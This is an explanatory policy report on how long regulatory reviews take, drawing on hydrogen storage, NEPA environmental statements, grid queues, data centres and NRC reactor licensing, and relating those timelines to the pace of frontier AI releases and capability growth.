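# How long government reviews of risky technologies take, and what pace of oversight suits advanced AI

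## What a review timeline consists of

In a regulatory review, a public authority examines a product or project, usually with the power to refuse it. Governments review nuclear reactors, pipelines, medicines and aircraft before anyone may build or sell them, and a review can take from weeks to many years. In 2026 the United States began to review frontier models, which are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at least as capable as any in existence, in the weeks before their release. These reviews share a small set of stages, and people who disagree about how long a review takes often disagree about which stages to count.

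### One application from start to finish

An imaginary company wants to build a hydrogen store in a country where a safety agency must approve large ones. The legislature has set a trigger, which is the test that decides whether a project needs review. In this case, the trigger is a capacity above 50 tonnes. Other triggers depend on what a product can do or what its maker intends it for. A trigger affects behaviour before any review starts, since the company could avoid review by building a 49-tonne store.

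The company wants 80 tonnes. It spends 400 days on site surveys, leak tests and the application. Agency staff first check that the application is complete. After 30 days they send back a list of missing documents, the company takes 40 days to supply them, and the agency accepts the application 10 days later. The review clock, which counts the time from the start of a review to its decision, starts only at that point. The legislature has set the agency a statutory deadline, a time limit written into law, of 180 days on that clock.

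On day 90 the agency's engineers ask for a new calculation of how a fire would spread, and under the rules the clock stops until the company answers, which takes 120 days. The agency approves the store on day 170 of the review clock, ten days before its deadline. Neighbours then challenge the permit in court. It remains valid during the case, but the company's lenders hold back their money until the judges uphold it 300 days later. Construction takes another 600 days.

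How long did the review take?

| What someone wants to know | What they count | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency meet its deadline? | The review clock | 170 |
| How long did the agency work on the file? | Completeness checks and review clock | 210 |
| How long from acceptance to decision? | Calendar time, with the company's answers | 290 |
| How long from first submission to decision? | Calendar time, with the missing documents | 370 |
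| How long from first plan to operation? | Total lead time | 1,670 |

All of these figures are correct, so a minister defending the agency can quote 170 days while the company's director quotes four and a half years. Agency staff held the file for about an eighth of the total lead time, so halving their working time would open the store 105 days sooner, a 6 percent reduction. But this calculation understates the agency's influence, because the company spent much of its 400 days of preparation satisfying the agency's requirements.

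The choice of average also matters. Suppose an agency decided five applications, in 6, 7, 8, 9 and 45 months. The median, or middle value, is 8 months, and the mean is 15. The median is more useful to a company with an ordinary project. The mean is more useful to an investor who funds many projects, because that investor also bears the cost of the 45-month case. Agencies usually compute durations from finished cases, so neither figure includes a sixth application that has been waiting for 60 months. If the agency decided it tomorrow, the mean would rise to 22.5 months and the median only to 8.5. Applications that companies give up on and withdraw may never enter the statistics.

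If the company wants to fit a new type of valve after the store opens, it proposes a post-approval change, and the agency decides whether a letter is enough or the change needs its own review. Hydrogen stores rarely change, but for products that their makers alter every few weeks, this decision can matter more than the length of the original review.

### Approval, notification and silence

The hydrogen store falls under an approval regime, so the company may not go ahead until an authority approves it. Under a notification regime, the company would have to inform the agency but could start building without waiting for a decision. The agency's engineers would then raise their question about fire during construction. Notification delays the company little, and its effect depends on what the authority may do afterwards, such as inspect, fine or order a halt. Some legislatures combine the two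 by requiring a company to give notice and then wait a fixed period in which the authority may object.

An approval regime with a deadline also needs a default on expiry, a rule for what happens if the deadline, say day 180, passes without a decision.

If an agency's silence at the deadline counts as approval, the company may build. This protects applicants from slow officials, but it exposes the public when the agency has too few engineers to finish the review. It also gives officials a reason to refuse the application as the deadline nears, or to stop the clock by asking another question. If silence counts as refusal, the company can't build, but it has a decision it can appeal. Many deadlines have no default. When the agency misses one of these, the application stays pending, and the company can ask a court to order a decision, which also takes time. A 180-day deadline is therefore close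 to a guarantee when approval is automatic, but little more than a target when there is no default.

### Two things called pacing

In debates about AI, "pacing" can refer to how fast oversight acts or to how fast developers may advance. Development pacing, the second sense, means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, as leading developers proposed in 2026. The two speeds can vary independently. An agency might clear every model in ten days while a separate rule allowed developers only one new generation a year. Or it might spend a year reviewing each public release while developers trained ever stronger models for their own use.

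Legal scholars have long used a similar phrase, the "pacing problem", for the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, warned in 1986 that technology was changing faster than the legal structure around it. The gap arises partly because legislators write rules for current conditions. In 1990 Congress imposed graduated obligations on states with too much ozone in their air and defined the steps by the ozone standard then in force. Seven years later the Environmental Protection Agency changed both the strictness and the form of the standard, so the steps no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. A trigger based on a fixed number can become outdated in the same way.

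Institutions themselves are also slow. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged monopoly in 2001, the judges noted that the conduct at issue was six years old, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Scholars of the pacing problem saw two possible solutions, slowing the technology or speeding up the law. They judged a slowdown very unlikely for any technology with economic or military value, which is one reason the proposals of 2026 are unusual.

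Making the law quicker has its own drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016). A regulator who answers the pacing problem by reviewing products sooner will therefore review them with less evidence. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect Collingridge's work with incrementalism, the practice of advancing in small steps. Small steps are attractive to a reviewer because each one yields some knowledge before the next makes change harder.

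### The life of a frontier model

AI developers already take some such steps. A developer first trains a frontier model on a vast body of text and other data, then trains it further on tasks and on how to respond. Next, the developer uses the model internally, often before anyone outside has access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing, the US developer's newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

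Internal use matters for oversight because part of that work is AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up research at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. Mowshowitz adds that, from public models alone, one could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that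 METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, oversight triggered only by public release starts late, because the model may already have spent weeks or months helping to build its successor.

The developer then stages the release, giving the model to a few vetted users first and to the public later. Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI* that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to cybersecurity professionals and selected business partners in April 2026, and brought abilities of that class to the public with Claude Fable 5 in June, six to ten weeks later. By November the company was giving users different levels of access instead of different release dates. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, came out together. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while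 organisations must apply for Mythos.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It launched the model on September 3, 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), and customers on business and higher-priced plans began to receive it a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that paying users and software developers would get it over the following week. The model therefore went from announcement to wide use in about a week, even though it was the first from OpenAI to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk, which made the case for scrutiny unusually strong.

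Updates after public release raise the valve problem again. Fable 5.2 kept its predecessor's name but was better at coding, reasoning and vision. The designers of a review regime must decide whether to treat such an update as a post-approval change or a new product.

The answer also affects the release interval, the time between one flagship model from a developer and the next. Anthropic launched Fable 5 around June 10, 2026 and Fable 5.2 152 days later, on November 9. Fable 5.1 came in between, so the average interval was 76 days, or about eleven weeks. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes a similar gap in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), where she writes that Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months. Counting only whole-number versions would give a much longer interval, both for Anthropic and for OpenAI, which released models such as GPT-5.6 before GPT-6 Astra.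 Even leaving out Fable 5.1, an authority responsible for both companies would have received Fable 5 in June, Astra 85 days later and Fable 5.2 another 67 days after that. With the hydrogen agency's 170-day clock, it would still have been examining Fable 5 when Fable 5.2 appeared.

### How fast capabilities grow

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much each new model adds, which release dates don't show. Researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task in a large set, mostly software work, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from 170 to 729. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023.

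METR updated the measurement on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 110 days. That pace surprised at least one specialist, Cotra, who in January had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

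The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizon to errors in the human task times, many of which are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for these errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more damaging objection is that the tasks may not represent real work. The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. METR's own new tasks support the objection. Faisal writes that when METR's staff asked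 models to design evaluations it could use, they judged none good enough, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. The 3.6-month figure thus describes work with a checkable answer, and progress on work that needs judgement is probably slower.

For checkable work, the doubling time shows how far the frontier moves during a review. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during a review of t months. It grows by about 21 percent in the 30-day window of the first US reviews of frontier models, about 60 percent over one of Anthropic's release intervals, nearly threefold over the hydrogen agency's 170 days, and tenfold over a full year. These factors measure the length of tasks, and the danger from a model need not grow at the same rate. A small gain could enable a model to break into a well-defended network, while a large gain in routine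 programming might add hardly any risk.

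## Environmental review of energy and infrastructure projects in the United States

Environmental review is the usual American example of slow government, and Congress has rewritten its rules three times since 2023. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before they take it. The act covers the government's own projects, such as dams, and other projects that need a federal permit, federal land or federal money. A company can build a solar farm on private land without a NEPA review if it needs no federal permit or money.

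### From exclusion to lawsuit

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency first decides how much study an action needs. If the action belongs to a class that the agency has already judged normally harmless, such as routine road repairs, a categorical exclusion applies and the agency usually does no further analysis. If no exclusion fits, and the agency expects no significant effects or cannot tell, it writes a short environmental assessment. It needs to write a full environmental impact statement only when it can reasonably foresee significant effects. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the act. Historically, about 95 percent or more of them ended in exclusions, 4 percent in assessments and 1 percent or less in full statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

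A full statement begins with a notice of intent in the government's official journal. The agency then collects suggestions on what to study, examines the project and its alternatives, including building nothing, and publishes a draft for public comment. It must respond to the comments in the final statement. It then signs a record of decision, traditionally at least 30 days later, and opponents can sue. For statements finished between 2010 and mid-2018, the draft took an average of 2.6 years, the final version another 1.5, and the decision about five months more.

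NEPA requires this procedure but no particular outcome. An agency may approve a mine that it finds will destroy a wetland, provided it studied the loss properly. The Supreme Court wrote that the act only prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A different law governs the permit, and a finished review neither grants nor denies it.

Opponents of a project cannot argue under NEPA that it is a bad idea, so they argue that the agency left something out, and agencies protect themselves by including as much as they can. This helps to explain why environmental impact statements are so long. In one sample of final statements from the 2010s, the main text averaged about 670 pages, with another 1,000 pages of appendices.

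### How long a full statement takes

The best figures come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), a report by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act. Council staff collected the dates of 1,903 final statements and measured the time from notice of intent to final statement. The median was 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 in 2019. Agencies finished 39 percent of the statements from 2021 to 2024 within two years, compared with 21 percent of those from 2013 to 2016.

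Critics of the process usually quote an older and much higher figure of 4.5 years, which is the mean time to the record of decision for 2010 to 2018. The median for the same period was 3.5 years, or 3.2 years if the count stops at the final statement. So of the 2.3-year difference between the older and newer figures, 1.3 years come from the change of measure and only about one year comes from faster reviews.

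The mean is higher than the median because some reviews take far longer than most. Of the 1,903 statements, agencies completed 118 within a year and 424 in one to two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The slowest reviews have also sped up less than typical ones. Between 2010–2018 and 2021–2024, the median time to a decision fell by 29 percent, while the mean fell by only 16 percent, from 4.5 years to 3.8.

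The council did not try to explain why some reviews took so long. Unlike the hydrogen agency, it counts time when a review is paused, so a review that sat untouched for five years while the applicant looked for money is recorded as five years longer. The data also leave out statements that agencies withdrew or have not finished.

Hardly any comparable data exist for the other 99 percent of reviews. Assessments at the Department of Transportation averaged 9.6 months, but that figure covers only those that began and ended between 2021 and 2023, so it excludes any that took longer than that period.

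There is less evidence for 2026. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, an online tracker, adds newer filings to the council's data and lists the statements still under way in March 2026. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from a group of legal scholars to House leaders that November, still cited the 2.2-year figure for 2024 as proof that recent reforms were already working. The yearly figures only modestly support that claim. The median had fallen to 2.5 years by 2021, before Congress set any deadline, and the share of reviews finished within two years was 41 percent in 2022, 33 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Most of these reviews also began before the reforms.

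### Deadlines, fees and emergencies

In June 2023, Congress set the first deadlines, giving agencies two years to complete a full statement and one year to complete an assessment. It also limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and assessments to 75. Appendices do not count toward these limits, so an agency can comply by moving text into them.

Nothing happens automatically when a deadline passes. An agency can extend a deadline, and if it misses one, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new date. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, was among the first to try this, in February 2024. Six months later the judge ruled that the claim was premature because the government could still meet or extend the deadline. The agency published its statement in June 2025, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the statement was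 late. The Congressional Research Service notes that other courts may follow this reasoning, in which case sponsors could sue only after a deadline has passed.

In July 2025 Congress added a paid fast track for environmental reviews. A sponsor who pays 125 percent of the review's expected cost gets a full environmental impact statement within one year or an environmental assessment within 180 days. The fee addresses staff shortages, which are one cause of delay, but it does not protect the finished document from a lawsuit.

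The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the government's land, had already gone further. In April 2025, citing the energy emergency that President Trump had declared in January, it gave its staff 14 days for an assessment and 28 days for a full statement. The procedures cover oil, gas, coal, uranium and several other sources, but not wind or solar power. The first project to use them was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which the department approved in 11 days that May. It was an easy case because the company planned to reopen an old underground mine and disturb only about three acres of new surface. The company broke ground in November, more than five months after the approval.

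The Supreme Court also shortened reviews by narrowing what they must contain. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal environmental impact statement ran to some 3,600 pages, but a lower court overturned the approval, partly because the agency had not fully studied the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency did not need to study either, and told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and detail of a review. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer, describes the effect in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a memo on the permitting bill. He writes that judges have become far more reluctant to suspend or cancel permits over a poor review, because agencies usually reach the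 same decision after redoing the work.

### The permitting law of December 2026

The Senate passed that bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026. The House followed by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it into law on December 3. Its main changes limit lawsuits against approved projects. Opponents now have 150 days to sue, down from as much as six years (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). Only people who commented on the review can sue, and a court that finds a flaw in the review can only send it back for correction while the project goes ahead.

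The law also reduces the number of reviews. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), lists provisions that let agencies combine several exclusions for one project and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so any effect on review times will take years to appear in the data.

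If an agency missed a deadline, the bill as introduced would require its senior career officials to spend at least half of each working week on the overdue review, and would bar the head of the agency from traveling more than 25 miles on official business until the review was finished. The Senate's amended text keeps the travel ban, according to *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by the Democratic members of the two committees responsible, ENR and EPW. Bookbinder doubts that such penalties are constitutional. But they fall on the people who control the work, whereas automatic approval would put the risk of a late review on the public.

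Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, noticed a late addition that may matter more. It appears to set a one-year deadline for all federal permits that need neither an environmental impact statement nor an environmental assessment, including many unrelated to energy. Congress held no hearing on the bill, and there is no committee report to clarify the provision.

Supporters see the limits on courts as the most important part of the reform. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that backed the bill, criticizes NEPA reviews as burdensome and vulnerable to litigation. Bookbinder replies that an agency has little reason to write a careful review if a careless one poses no risk to the project. This objection is serious, but his own remark about judges weakens it. If an agency nearly always reaches the same decision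 the second time, halting the project in the meantime mostly causes delay. It is harder to know how the threat of a halt, which the new law gives up, affected the quality of agencies' first drafts.

Bookbinder raises another drawback of shorter reviews that debates about duration rarely mention. When a review is shorter, a project's neighbours have less time to find out about it, organise and press for changes, even if the analysis is just as good.

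### Does the review cause the delay?

The strongest case against blaming NEPA for delays comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation. Its *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* reviews more than 40 studies and government reports. One report attributed between 68 and 84 percent of delays, depending on the agency, to factors outside the NEPA process. In ten years of Forest Service data, environmental assessments and impact statements took up about a fifth of the planned time from proposal to completion. The most often cited causes of delay were short budgets, poor coordination between authorities, and other laws such as the Endangered Species Act.

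These findings probably hold for the average project, but they are weaker evidence about the largest ones, because a forest-thinning plan and an interstate pipeline have little in common. Money seems to matter for big projects too. In the data for 2010 to 2018, reviews took 3.7 years on average for privately financed projects, compared with 4.5 for all projects and 5.2 for construction projects of all kinds. Private sponsors lose money every month a project is delayed and can pay for consultants.

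Opponents have historically challenged fewer than 1 percent of actions under the act in court. This rate doesn't show the risk of a lawsuit for a large project such as a pipeline, because agencies take about 100,000 actions a year but finish only about 127 full statements. The rate could stay below 1 percent even if someone sued over every full statement. *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, a comparison of earlier bills on Representative Scott Peters's website, gives an average delay of nearly four years for projects that end up in court. That is longer than the typical review, and it explains why Congress focused on the courts in 2026.

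Shortening a review may not bring a project sooner to the point where nobody can stop it. Agencies with short reviews have been sued more often than agencies with long ones. This doesn't prove that haste leads to lawsuits, since the Forest Service, long the most frequent defendant, manages land where logging and grazing have well-organised opponents.

Besides environmental review, a reactor needs a federal licence, and a pipeline or dam may need a state to certify that it will not harm water quality. The state has at most one year to decide, and it loses its say if it misses the deadline. Despite this deadline, California and Oregon put off deciding on several dams on the Klamath River for more than a decade. By agreement with the states, the company that owned the dams withdrew and resubmitted its request every year, which restarted the one-year period. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019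 that the states had waived their rights.

New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. A plant's owner must apply to the local grid operator, whose engineers calculate whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades the owner must pay for. When one applicant drops out, the engineers may have to redo the calculations for those behind it. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage in these queues at the end of 2024, well above the capacity of all the power plants in the country. Many of the requests are speculative, and most will never lead to a plant. Plants that opened in 2023 typically did so about five years after their owners applied, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. This is longer than the median time to complete a federal environmental impact statement, and the wait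 also applies to plants that need no federal review.

### One transmission line, from plan to power

The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line runs about 100 miles from eastern Iowa to the outskirts of Madison, Wisconsin. More than a hundred wind and solar projects depended on it to connect to the grid.

| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | The regional grid operator approves the line | 0 |
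| October 2016 | A federal agency publishes its notice of intent | 58 |
| December 2018 | Draft statement | 84 |
| October 2019 | Final statement, weeks after Wisconsin's approval | 94 |
| January 2020 | Federal record of decision | 97 |
| May 2020 | Iowa's approval | 101 |
| January 2022 | A judge blocks the crossing of a wildlife refuge | 121 |
| July 2023 | An appeals court largely reverses the ruling | 139 |
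| March 2024 | The judge blocks a land swap for the crossing | 147 |
| May 2024 | The appeals court lifts the block | 149 |
| September 2024 | The whole line goes into operation | 153 |

The federal environmental impact statement took 36 months, just under a quarter of the total. If the agency had met today's two-year deadline and everything else had gone as before, the line would have opened after almost twelve years instead of almost thirteen. Nearly five years passed before the federal review began. By the end of 2023, the utilities had built almost the whole line and were waiting to finish a stretch of roughly a mile across the refuge on the Mississippi.

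The one-quarter share understates NEPA's role, because the opponents also used it in court. But they relied on the law that protects wildlife refuges too, and a judge can still halt a project under that law. The 2026 act would have removed only some of their arguments.

The bill's grid provisions may do more for lines like this one. They give federal authorities more power over the route and approval of some interstate lines (Geman 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*), which would make it harder for a single state to delay one. Even environmental groups that fought the bill consider its transmission reforms vital to the country's climate goals (St. John 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*).

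### Data centres

These delays affect AI developers directly, because they need data centres to train and run their models, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Slow permits and grid connections therefore limit how fast developers can add computing power, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

Most data centres never go through a full federal review. They are built on private land and need planning permission from a county or city, and usually an air-quality permit for their backup generators. Connecting to the grid tends to take longest. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, the utility Dominion Energy told developers in 2024 that a large new site might wait up to seven years for power.

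Construction can be much faster than environmental review. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days to get its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, running in 2024. The grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment did not need one. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site had started work. Neighbours had by then been breathing the exhaust before any authority had ruled on it. When official review takes many times as long as construction, developers have a strong motive to find a way around it.

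In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or meet certain other tests. The order called for new categorical exclusions and for sites on federal land. It could do little about the wait for a grid connection, and in October the energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to write rules for connecting large users. One proposal was a 60-day study for sites that bring their own power supply or agree to cut their consumption when power is short.

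The 2026 law adds provisions to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, which addresses a common local complaint. But the legal scholars who wrote to the House named AI data centres and the fossil fuel industry as the law's main beneficiaries. They also reported that voters had just approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict large data centres. Planning permission remains mostly a local matter, so a county can still block a developer that has a quick federal permit and a place in the grid queue.

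## Licensing nuclear reactors

A new reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well as an environmental impact statement. The NRC has regulated civilian reactors since 1975 and can refuse any it does not find safe enough.

### From first talks to a licence

The company and the NRC's staff usually start talking years before the application, mainly about what evidence the staff will want. When the application arrives, the staff check that it is complete and formally accept it, which starts the review clock. Safety engineers then examine the design, send written questions, run their own calculations and publish a safety evaluation. Meanwhile, their colleagues write the environmental impact statement. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives a separate opinion.

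For a new plant, the commissioners (up to five) must next hold a hearing, even if nobody objects, to check that the staff did their work properly. Opponents can also ask for a contested hearing if they have a specific technical or legal objection. The commissioners then vote.

Under the older procedure, a company first gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating licence. It can start building before it has finished the design, but it risks the NRC demanding changes to a half-built plant. That happened often in the last big round of construction, according to ENR's *Measuring the Significance of A New Nuclear Powerplant License*. A combined licence covers both building and operating, and requires a nearly finished design at the start. A designer can also have a reactor certified without naming a site, so later applicants need not argue about the design again.

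The NRC charges applicants a standard rate of $337 an hour, and developers of advanced reactors $154, according to its *Fee Schedules Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The way the agency raises money makes it unlikely that it prolongs reviews to maximise its fees, as President Trump has accused it of doing. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly its whole budget from the industry. Of the $819 million due in 2026, only $188 million was to come from fees for specific services. Existing licence holders pay the rest in annual fees, so billing an applicant for an extra hour mostly lowers those annual fees. A long queue of work could still help the agency to argue for a bigger budget.

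### How safe is safe enough

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. Nobody can measure such small risks directly, so engineers instead use the benchmark that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If each of the roughly 94 American reactors just met that benchmark, one would suffer core damage about once a century.

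Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant would suffer core damage. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its emergency generators fail in one such outage in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case in ten. This path leads to core damage once in 200,000 years, which is a twentieth of the allowed frequency of once in 10,000 years. The engineers add the frequencies of all the paths to get the plant's total.

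The method fails when one cause defeats several safeguards that the engineers treated as independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out almost all the emergency generators. The NRC therefore doesn't treat the goals as a pass mark, and applicants must also satisfy fixed engineering rules. The numbers still help the staff decide which questions deserve their time.

### Three reviews

| | NuScale design certification | Vogtle combined licence | TerraPower construction permit |
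|---|---|---|---|
| Application | December 31, 2016 | March 28, 2008 | March 28, 2024 |
| Acceptance | March 23, 2017 | May 30, 2008 | May 21, 2024 |
| Safety evaluation | August 28, 2020 | August 2011 | Late 2025 |
| Final decision | In force February 2023 | February 9, 2012 | March 4, 2026 |
| Months from acceptance to safety evaluation | 41 | 38 | About 18 |
| Months from application to final decision | 74 | 46 | 23 |
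| Plant in operation | Never built | July 2023 and April 2024 | Expected in 2030 |

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself without pumps and submitted a 12,000-page application to the NRC. The staff published their safety evaluation within the scheduled 42 months (NRC, 2020). The NRC then took another 30 months to certify the design, which it does by writing it into its regulations, bringing the total to six years. By then NuScale wanted to sell a version with about 50% more power, which needed a new review. The first customer cancelled its order in 2023 because of rising costs, and nobody ever built the original design. The NRC approved the more powerful version in May 2025.

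The utility Southern Company added two large reactors to the Vogtle power station in Georgia. The NRC let the company start preparing the foundations in August 2009, during the review, and issued the licences on February 10, 2012, according to the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project* reports that the agency's chairman voted against issuing them. The second reactor opened more than twelve years after licensing, about seven years late, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate. The review took 46 of the 193 months from application to completion. Halving the review would have shortened the total time by at most 12 percent.

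Licensing did affect construction, however. In April 2012 inspectors found badly installed steel reinforcement, according to a timeline by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposed federal support for the project. Because a combined licence fixes the design, the company had to get the licence amended before it could pour the foundation of the reactor building in March 2013. Larger problems came later, including the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor's designer.

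TerraPower is building a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It chose the site in 2021 and spent years in talks with the NRC before it applied. The staff planned a 27-month review but needed about 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The commissioners approved the construction permit 21 months after the NRC accepted the application. The NRC (2026) noted that the company still needs a separate operating licence. TerraPower had begun work on the non-nuclear parts of the plant in June 2024, within weeks of the application's acceptance, so the review delayed only part of the construction.

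### The 18-month limit

Congress used the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 to press the NRC to speed up. The act lowered the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants and told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), went much further. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a reactor, and a year to decide whether an old one may keep running. The NRC may pause the deadline only for "applicant failure". TerraPower's review was the fastest of the three and covered only construction, but it would have missed the 18-month limit by more than three months.

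The order's main evidence is that the government authorised 133 later-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Those two, the Vogtle reactors, took about three times as long to build as to license. American utilities also stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs had risen sharply. The drop therefore shows little about how much the reviews held back new reactors.

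By October 2026 the NRC had introduced the penalty for missing the deadline, but its fee rule that June had left the deadline itself to a later rule. The penalty is a cap on the fees for each review, and it applies to applications accepted from October 1. If a review costs more than the cap, the staff keep working and the agency has to absorb the excess, which it can't charge to the applicant or other licence holders. The application is not automatically approved or refused when the deadline passes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, objected that the caps conflicted with existing law and were premature without a deadline to enforce.

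The NRC can raise a fee cap only if the applicant is at fault. *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), an NRC instruction to staff, gives examples of fault: late or incomplete answers, a change of materials, or a new site. Managers must approve each finding of fault. The hydrogen agency could stop its clock just by asking a question. The NRC's rules largely close that loophole, but they also give staff a reason to ask fewer questions.

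Other new rules change the licensing procedure. The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year, each taking five to seven years, but in May 2026 it had 33 under way, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It had already finished Part 53, a set of licensing rules for reactors of any type, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. In July it proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor licensing rules, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

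Contested hearings often took years. Under an October 2026 rule, they will start as soon as the NRC admits an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. Most should end within about a year, and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Holding the hearing during the staff review saves time without shortening either, but opponents must begin their case before they can read the finished safety evaluation.

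### What slowed the old reviews

Many people in the field blame the delays on poor applications and changing requirements, and there are examples of both. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a reactor start-up, after 22 months because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. A strict deadline would only have made the refusal come sooner. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, and owners had to rebuild parts of them.

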